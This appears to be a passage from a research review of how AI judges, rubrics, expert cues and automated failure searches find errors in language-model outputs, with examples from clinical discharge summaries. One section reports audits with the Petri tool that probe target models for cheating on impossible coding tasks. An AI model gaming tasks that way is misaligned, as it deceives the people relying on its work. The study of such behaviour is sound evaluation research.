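Deng and colleagues took old rubrics from 917 RubricBench questions and tested the system on 230 others. The judge was DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a fairly recent model. It was right 47.1% of the time with rubrics that another model, Qwen3.7-flash, wrote from the question alone, 50.7% with RubricRAG, 53.3% with RubricDuo and 75.1% with human rubrics. RubricDuo therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the question-only rubrics and the human ones.

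The benefit also shrank when a newer model wrote the rubrics. With Qwen3.5-flash, RubricDuo raised accuracy from 45.5% to 55.0%. With Qwen3.8-flash, accuracy rose only from 54.9% to 55.9%, which could be chance. The newer model seems to have already had most of what the old rubrics could add, but its accuracy was still about 20 points below that achieved with the human criteria.

RubricDuo's seemingly better result on HealthBench mostly reflects how the test defined the better answer. The test counted physician-written answers as better, but those answers often do poorly on physicians' rubrics. RubricDuo picked them 52.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the physicians' own rubrics.

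### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, came much closer to human performance. They think models write poor criteria because they describe a good answer in general terms, when a judge needs to know what separates two answers that both look good. Their method works in four steps:

1. GPT-OSS-120B reads pairs of answers from which people have chosen the better one, and proposes criteria that the better answer meets more fully.
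2. A small program learns which criteria to use for which kinds of question, and how much weight to give each.
3. The system finds the pairs that these criteria still get wrong or only just get right. It writes convincing but inferior answers to the same questions and uses them to propose more criteria.
4. After three rounds, it has a bank of 1,024 criteria. For a new question it selects six, before seeing any answers.

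On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B was right 82.8% of the time with these criteria, 83.1% with the human ones and 59.0% with its own. The same bank of criteria also helped four other judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose accuracy rose from 64.4% with its own criteria to 80.2%. None of the five judges was among the leading models at the end of 2026.

| Source of the criteria | Judge | Judge's accuracy with them | With criteria written from the question alone | With human criteria |
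|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions (RubricRAG) | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 50.7% | 47.1% | 75.1% |
| Old criteria that make the same check (RubricDuo) | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 53.3% | 47.1% | 75.1% |
| People's choices between answers (Support Vector Rubrics) | GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8% | 59.0% | 83.1% |

The learned criteria did not reproduce the human ones. The judge reached different verdicts with the two sets on 26.8% of the pairs. It got 194 pairs wrong with the human rubrics, but it got most of these, 152, right with the learned criteria. Sun and colleagues examined the other 42, which the judge got wrong with both sets. They attributed 18 to taste, 19 to criteria that the judge could not apply reliably, such as a rule that the answer must start with a verb, and 5 to mistakes in the original labels.

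There are two reasons to doubt that the bank contains the equivalent of expert knowledge. First, the system learned from about 36,000 pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the test, but the system could still have learned the tastes of the people who labelled both sets. Second, many of the criteria are very general, such as whether an answer uses the same language as the question.

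The weights seem to matter more than the criteria. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues gave all six selected criteria equal weight, but was still 81.5% when they used only one criterion for each question. One general criterion could probably replace a whole human rubric only if something simple separates many of the pairs. RubricBench favours pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more polished, so preferring answers that stick to the request may be enough to judge many of them correctly. On three broader tests of the same kind, the criteria raised the average score only from 87.0 to 87.2.

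The human rubrics were better where a good answer depended on working out what the user wanted. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the judge using the learned criteria rated a neat list of suggestions higher than the rewritten statement. When another user pasted 29 numbers with no explanation, it rated a confident calculation higher than a reply asking what the numbers were.

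### Editing answers to compare two rubrics

Two rubrics can give similar scores to a set of answers for different reasons. Skalnes, Price and colleagues compared rubrics more directly in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026). They edited an answer so that it met or failed every criterion in one rubric, with as few other changes as possible, and checked what happened to its score on the other rubric.

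The test used 105 HealthBench questions, answers from GPT-5.6-Terra, and rubrics from the physicians and from three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5). Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge.

| Change to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fails all the model's criteria | Fails 55–70% of the physicians' criteria that it had met |
| Fails all the physicians' criteria | Fails 40–65% of the model's criteria that it had met |
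| Meets all the model's criteria | Meets 11% of the physicians' criteria that it had failed, if Opus 5 wrote the rubric; no reliable gain for the other two |
| Meets all the physicians' criteria | A reliable gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

Skalnes and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed one criterion at a time. This test matters because making an answer fail a whole list of criteria may ruin it, and a ruined answer would score worse on almost any rubric. Editing an answer to meet a model-written criterion it had failed did not raise its score on the physicians' rubric 82% to 87% of the time, while editing an answer to fail a criterion it had met did not lower its score only 47% to 57% of the time.

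A likely explanation is that GPT-5.6-Terra's answers already covered the obvious points, which both physicians and models include in their rubrics. The answers missed less obvious points, where the physicians' and models' rubrics had little in common. A hospital could therefore use a model-written rubric to detect when a new version of its software is much worse, but it would be unwise to assume that physicians would prefer a model trained to satisfy that rubric.

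The models' rubrics seldom covered the physicians' criteria that answers failed, which are the ones that matter for a tool that looks for errors. But Skalnes and colleagues did not compare the physicians' rubrics with rubrics by other physicians for the same questions. If meeting one physician's criteria also did little to raise an answer's score on another physician's rubric, the gap would reflect differences between any two rubric writers rather than something physicians know that models do not.

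### Cues for spotting AI-written text

Research on recognising AI-written text offers a useful parallel, although such text need not contain errors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had people read 300 articles, half of them written by AI. Four readers with little experience using language models for writing did barely better than chance. The majority vote of five readers who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article.

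The five relied on different cues. One noticed that AI models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, and nobody else picked up on this. Two concentrated on grammar or on lists of exactly three examples, one on how the article flowed, and one on whether the quotations sounded natural. Russell and colleagues paid each of them for a list of cues, combined the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to two models. These are the averages over the five sets of articles:

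| Model and instruction | Hit rate without → with guidebook | False alarm rate without → with guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 71% → 76% | 7% → 9% |
| GPT-4o, reason first | 42% → 78% | 2% → 10% |
| o1, answer only | 63% → 47% | 5% → 0% |
| o1, reason first | 54% → 45% | 4% → 0% |

The guidebook mostly made GPT-4o readier to call a text AI-written, and it made o1 less ready. It didn't make either model much like the readers whose cues it contained. In the second row, GPT-4o caught nearly twice as much AI text with the guidebook, but its false alarms rose fivefold. Converting these rates to d′, the measure that Evans and colleagues used for mammograms, gives 1.9 without the guidebook and 2.1 with it. For o1, in the first row, d′ is 2.1 both times.

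The readers also knew things that the guidebook did not convey. Russell and colleagues gave the guidebook to another model, o1-pro, and told it to write articles that avoided the cues. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of these articles, whereas GPT-4o with the guidebook caught 3%. The readers succeeded partly because o1-pro left some of the cues in. But they also found new ones, such as how often these articles gave people titles like "Dr." and "Prof.". They could evidently recognise unfamiliar cues, a skill that a list of known cues does not teach.

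Less than two years later, models could tell who wrote a text without the list. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models who had written a text, without giving them any cues. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. On a much larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written.

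The models' explanations mentioned many cues that earlier research had found, such as hedged claims and stories that spell out their moral. The models may have learned these cues from the many lists of signs of AI writing already published, including Russell and colleagues' own, rather than working them out alone. If so, the experts' cues reached the models through training data, not a rubric.

Models' stated reasons need checking as much as people's do. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it mentioned a date before language models existed. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts about the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same test twice. Researchers cannot easily run this kind of test on a radiologist, who would remember the first version of the scan.

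### Whether experts add knowledge or direct attention

An expert's criterion can help a judge by supplying a fact it lacks or by prompting it to check something it could already check. Skalnes and colleagues mention a criterion that requires guidance on the acetaminophen (paracetamol) dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. This would give new information to a judge that lacked the fact that the dose depends on weight, but would only prompt a judge that already had this fact to use it.

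Most of the gap on RubricBench seems to arise because the judges overlook things they already know. More than a third of the questions are general chat, and even on the technical ones, most language models would know, for example, that a short program cannot convert every database query. Stronger judges gained about as much from the human rubrics as weaker ones, though they should have gained less if the problem were missing knowledge. Desai and colleagues also found that just asking for observations before a verdict can help. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than 10 points at recognising when the ideas in an AI-written text had come from a person.

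Experts' criteria also establish how much each consideration should count. The judge that chose incomplete code for its better explanation had detected that the code was incomplete but gave this too little weight. Similarly, the learned criteria in Support Vector Rubrics were much less useful without their weights.

HealthBench is harder to interpret. A current model very likely knows what the McRoberts manoeuvre involves and, if asked, would probably agree that a person in labour cannot perform it alone. Other criteria may contain things physicians learn from practice and rarely write down. Dhole found that AI judges preferred physicians' answers over deliberately poor ones more often when given the physicians' specific criteria than when given five general ones, such as accuracy and completeness. But a specific criterion often tells the judge both where to look and what the right answer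 is, so this comparison does not show whether the criteria helped by supplying knowledge or by directing attention.

To tell whether a judge lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it, researchers could turn each criterion into a question that does not contain the answer. For example, before showing the judge any discharge summaries, they could ask it how much apixaban a patient should take in the first week after a new clot. If the judge gives the right dose but later passes a summary with the wrong one, it had the knowledge and failed to use it.

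A fuller test would plant errors in some summaries, leave others correct, and vary how much the guidance reveals:

| Guidance | Example |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Unrelated topic | "Check that the follow-up appointment has a date." |
| Topic only | "Check the apixaban dose against the day treatment started." |
| Full criterion | "For a new clot, the dose is 10 mg twice a day for the first seven days." |

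Suppose the judge catches 40 of 100 planted errors with no guidance, 42 with the unrelated topic, 75 with the right topic and 80 with the full criterion, while its false alarms stay the same. Naming the right topic would then account for 33 of the extra errors caught, and the pharmacist's factual knowledge for only 5. She would still have contributed a good deal by knowing which topic to check. To test whether the judge could identify that topic without her, researchers would have to add a condition in which it generates its own list of topics.

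The answer affects how much expert time a hospital would need. Reminders to check doses against dates could work for thousands of summaries, and newer models may start making such checks without being told. A fact known only within one hospital, such as a surgeon's practice of restarting a blood thinner a day later than the guidelines advise, would still have to come from someone who works there.

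## Automated failure search guided by expert knowledge

An AI judge checks only the outputs people give it. Suppose a language model that writes patient summaries gets the apixaban dose wrong only when a patient starts the drug a day or two before going home. A hospital might see one such summary a month, and its judge couldn't catch the error until one appeared. An automated failure search could produce hundreds in an afternoon by inventing patients who fit that description and having the model write their summaries. But someone or something has to decide which patients to invent, and an expert's cues might help.

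### How a cue could steer a search

One of the invented pharmacist's cues was that the summary had only one line for apixaban and no date for a dose change. A search could use this cue in five steps. The numbers in these steps are also invented.

1. Restate the cue as a condition that a program can check: "The patient started apixaban for a new clot less than seven days before discharge, and the summary gives no date for the change to 5 mg." A condition can also compare two outputs. If the program moves the start of treatment back by ten days and changes nothing else, the apixaban instructions should change. If they stay the same, at least one of the two summaries is wrong. Software engineers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation.

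2. Generate inputs that are likely to trigger the error. The program writes 200 patient records in which treatment for a clot began less than a week before discharge. It varies the day, the length of the stay and whether the start date appears in the doctor's notes or only in the drug chart. Each record has a twin in which treatment began ten days earlier.

3. Screen the outputs. The model writes the summaries, and 36 of the 200 meet the condition.

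4. Send the flagged summaries to the pharmacist, along with a random sample of the others. She confirms 30 errors. The other six summaries are fine, because they say "for five more days" instead of giving a date. Among 40 unflagged summaries, she finds two that do give a date but count the seven days from discharge instead of from the first dose.

5. Revise the cue. The program now accepts a number of days, works out the correct date from the first dose and compares it with the summary. The pharmacist also mentions rivaroxaban, a similar drug with a higher dose for the first three weeks, which gives the next search a starting point.

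The final condition is a rule for the right answer and no longer describes what the pharmacist noticed. Her cue was useful mainly for directing the program's search.

Researchers have tried several of these steps separately. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 tests of three older language models with 36 metamorphic relations, such as the rule that paraphrasing an input should not change the output. The models broke the relations 18% of the time on average. But in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers checked 937 violations of such relations by hand, and only around 60% seem to have been real failures. Language models can also write the relations. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), warns that some of these sound plausible but are logically invalid,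 and suggests that domain experts review them.

For the second step, *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a way to divide a fixed number of tests between new topics and variations on inputs already tried. For the last step, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes developers who showed experts a chatbot's answers next to an AI judge's ratings. The experts could then see how the judge had interpreted their criteria and say whether that interpretation was wrong.

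### How many flags are real

The pharmacist confirmed five out of six flags because all the patients the program invented were at risk of the error. In a search through a hospital's ordinary outputs, a much smaller share of flags would be real. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a cue has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 16 of the wrong outputs and 98 of the 980 correct ones. Only 14% of those 114 flags are real, so an expert has to read about seven flagged outputs to find each error.

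A second cue can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. This means that among the wrong outputs, the presence of one cue does not make the other more or less likely, and that the same holds among the correct outputs. With two independent cues that have the same rates, the average results would be:

| What the program flags | Wrong outputs flagged, out of 20 | Correct outputs flagged, out of 980 | Share of flags that are real |
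|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the first cue | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Outputs with both cues | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Outputs with either cue | 19 | 186 | 9% |

Requiring both cues saves the expert a lot of reading but misses seven errors instead of four. Accepting either cue finds almost all the errors but produces about 205 flags.

Cues from the same expert are often not independent. "Only one line for apixaban" and "no date for a change" are nearly the same observation. If the second cue were present in half of the first cue's false alarms instead of a tenth, 49 false alarms would remain, and only 21% of the flags would be correct. Several AI reviewers are not necessarily independent either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used a team of AI agents to look for software defects, documents three cases in which the agents all agreed on a wrong finding. They may have shared a misconception from their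 training data.

Generating risky inputs can raise the share of flags that are correct without adding a second cue. If 200 of 1,000 generated summaries were wrong, the original cue would raise 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 67% of the flags would be correct. However, a 20% error rate among invented patients does not measure how often real patients get the wrong dose.

### Tools that combine people and programs

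CheckList, an early testing tool, provides the clearest measurement of what a written list adds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) briefly described general language abilities worth testing, such as handling negation and the order of events. They then asked 18 people with experience in language software to look for faults in a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Each person had two hours and worked under one of three conditions.

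| Help given | Abilities tested | Tests written | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 7.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List and a tool for writing many similar tests | 7.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |

The list more than doubled the number of serious faults found. With only six people in each group, the size of the gain is uncertain, but people with the list clearly looked in more places. However, the researchers drew the list from their general knowledge of language, not from interviews with specialists. No group received a different list, so the study cannot show whether this one was especially good.

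AdaTest automates more of the work. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes how a person supplies a few example tests and GPT-3 writes dozens of variations. The program runs them and ranks the most likely failures first. The person discards invalid tests and keeps the good ones, which become examples for the next round. Ten people with a background in the field found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. This comparison shows how much the program helped, but not how much the people contributed, because nobody ran the same loop without them.

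A later version, AdaTest++, comes closest to a search guided by elicited knowledge. For *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked six researchers to think aloud while testing a program that labels text as positive or negative. Each had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. One found that the program labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would make the same mistake on other sentences that start happily and end unhappily. Rastogi and colleagues turned such strategies into five fill-in-the-blank instructions for the language model that writes the tests.

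Six people from industry then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, on one of two tasks. In both tasks, 37% of the failures they found came directly from the experts' instructions. No group worked without the instructions, so the six might have found some of those failures anyway. They found 0.83 failures a minute. The rate with the original AdaTest was 0.6 to 2 a minute, but on simpler tasks.

Other tools get their ideas for what to test from a language model. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, which has a model list concepts related to a task and recommends some to the tester. Both experts and non-experts thought of more things to test, and more varied ones, when they used it. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also writes the tests automatically. It found hundreds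 of kinds of task on which leading models of the time systematically failed. Neither project measured what a specialist's cues would have added to the model's ideas, which take almost no effort to generate.

### Critics, error maps and AI auditors

A critic is a model trained to point out problems in another model's output. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, on mistakes that people had inserted and described, and on people's ratings of its critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that people wrote more thorough critiques with CriticGPT's help than alone. Teams of a person and CriticGPT also reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT did by itself, so the study measured one human contribution, filtering out false alarms. It did not separate the effect of people's knowledge of bugs from the general benefit of training on many examples.

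More guidance can also make AI checkers too strict. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the CheckList paper), had five language models check work on 19 compliance tasks, and varied how much detail the checkers saw about the steps another model claimed to have taken. The checkers caught nearly all the errors either way, because they could always see the contradicting evidence. But some rejected more correct work when they saw more detail. A long list of an expert's warning signs might have the same effect.

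ErrorMap starts with answers already known to be wrong instead of searching for them. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, gave a language model each wrong answer along with any reference answer and other models' correct answers. The model identified the first major mistake in each wrong answer, gave it a short label, and then grouped the labels into broader categories. This process produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error types, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets.

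The people involved supplied the benchmarks but no cues. Even so, the second most common type of error, leaving out something required, matches the incomplete answers that the NASA scientists complained about, and another type covers misunderstood requirements. A model can evidently name broad kinds of error without interviewing anyone. But "leaves out something required" is too broad to guide a program to a specific test case, such as a patient who started apixaban on Tuesday. The check on the categories' accuracy was also easy, because another model only had to choose between the assigned category and a random alternative. It chose the assigned one 92% of the time.

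AI auditors start from instructions instead of known errors. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, a person supplies a seed instruction that describes the type of audit. One model then invents a situation and plays the user, and a single judge model or a panel of judges scores how the target model behaved. Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026).

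Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor extra material and measured the effect. One behaviour they looked for was cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. When the auditor could read records of the target model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average cheating score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase remained when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract, a paragraph describing the problem and how the benchmark tests for it.

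This is encouraging for written cues, since one paragraph had most of the effect of a large file of examples. But the records made no such difference when Slater and colleagues set up the cheating test differently, and had no consistent effect on two other behaviours. Giving the auditor real software to draw on lowered the cheating score in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The scores depend on the situations that the auditor invents, so they do not measure what share of a known set of failures it would find. Slater and colleagues did not compare specialists' instructions with anyone else's.

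### Whether a cue works in a new setting or on a new model

One good reason to expect experts' cues to transfer badly is that a cue depends on its context. In the AdaTest++ study, the instruction for filling in sentence templates produced nearly a third of the failures found in a question-answering program but none in a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

Interviews may also miss what matters for a particular decision. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) found that general interviews gave language models information about people's traits but not about the rules those people used to decide specific dilemmas. The people interviewed were not specialists discussing their work. A CDM interview should do better because it goes through real decisions one by one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

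The second reason is that new models make new errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics. One problem was set in four dimensions, but the agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a related paper that hold only in five. A physicist who noticed this might write down the cue "uses the five-dimensional formula", but that cue would find nothing in the work of Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that solved the problem. A better-worded cue might still help find errors in new models' work.

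On a different problem, however, Opus took its starting data from a published paper even though the question specified other data. The cue "copies something from the source that the question has changed" would cover all three mistakes. This is only one example, and the right wording is easy to find after seeing the errors. Still, it suggests that an interviewer should ask the expert what kind of mistake a cue points to, as well as record the cue.

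The third reason is that developers can train a cue away, which is a problem if the error remains. A model that has learned to put a date after every apixaban dose would pass the pharmacist's first condition even if all the dates were wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg had a similar problem. They retrained a model that had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative, and it then labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports quickly finding about five more kinds of fault per concept after people had used AdaTest until failures became hard to find.

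These results suggest that a cue is more useful as a starting point for a search than as a permanent test. Ribeiro and Lundberg took a small set of tests built for Microsoft's text-labelling program and ran them on Google's. The tests on most topics revealed failures at once. Those on immigration did not, but one round of newly suggested tests on that topic did. Whenever its supplier replaces the model, a hospital could similarly run the new one on old patient records, remeasure each cue's hit rate and false alarm rate, and search for failures near the cues that had stopped working.

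### When the expert is wrong

So far, the expert's verdict has settled whether a flagged output was an error, but relying on that verdict is becoming less safe. In TheoPhysEval, the best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems, but at first it seemed to have failed several more. Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in their solutions. After the physicists corrected the errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. People found the errors because Astra's answers differed from the physicists', although Astra had not pointed the errors out.

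The same thing happened on a larger scale with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 98 rejected questions. The audit attributed 86 of the rejections to the benchmark, four to the grading and only eight to the model.

As models improve, a larger share of their disagreements with experts will come from the experts' mistakes. If a model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and the expert is wrong on 40 others, they will disagree on 60, and the model will be right on two-thirds of those. Even a careful expert can spoil the results of a search. In the earlier example, the cue flagged 16 wrong outputs and 98 correct ones. If the pharmacist recognises all 16 errors but also marks 5% of the correct outputs as wrong, she will report about 21 errors, about five of which are actually correct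 outputs. She might then revise the cue to find more outputs like those five, and a developer who trained on her corrections would make the model worse.

A second expert could reduce this risk by working out the answer without seeing the model's answer or the first expert's. This is slow for a physics calculation but quick for a standard dose. The second expert should also check some outputs where the first expert agreed with the model, because both may have made the same mistake.

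### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have measured what cues from CDM interviews add to an automated failure search. Rastogi and colleagues used think-aloud sessions rather than CDM interviews and had no comparison group. Cho and colleagues compared the relevant kinds of guidance, but for tutoring, where nobody had to find an error.

A hospital and a research team could run the missing study with 5,000 AI-written discharge summaries. Before any search began, a panel would check every summary against the patient's records and fix the list of errors. Suppose it found 100 wrong summaries. The same search program would then choose 500 summaries to open under each of four conditions:

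| Condition | What the program receives | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | An instruction to find errors | How well the program searches unaided |
| Model-written cues | A list that a language model writes from its own knowledge | Whether a list helps when no expert has contributed |
| Expert-stated cues | A list from CDM interviews with pharmacists | What the pharmacists' accounts add to that |
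| Inferred cues | A list that a language model infers from the same pharmacists' past decisions | Whether their decisions reveal more than their accounts |

Opening summaries at random would find about ten of the 100 errors. Researchers would score each search on its hits and false alarms. Because every search uses the same summaries, they could also compare two searches by the errors that only one of them found. If the expert-stated cues alone led to 15 errors and the model-written cues alone led to five, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 24. But if all 15 were versions of the same apixaban mistake, the pharmacists would have contributed only one discovery, so the panel should also group the errors by kind before the search.

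The interviews and past decisions would have to involve other patients, or the lists might just describe the answers. Several pharmacists should each provide a separate list, so that the result does not depend on one unusually good or bad informant. The panel's work would be the main expense. Trials in other fields could be cheaper if they used existing collections such as *FindTheFlaws* (2025), in which domain experts have validated the errors.

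A fixed set of summaries can only test how well cues help a program choose which summaries to read. To test whether cues also help it invent patient cases that expose errors, researchers could train faults into a model, such as omitting the starting dose whenever the clot was an incidental finding on a scan, and count how many each search found. The pharmacists would have to be interviewed without knowing what the faults were. Some faults should also resemble errors that real systems make, because cues from experience cannot be expected to reveal arbitrary ones.

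The team should then repeat the study with the supplier's next model, using the same lists. If the expert-stated cues kept their advantage, one round of interviews could be enough for years, but if they lost most of it, the hospital would need new interviews with every release.
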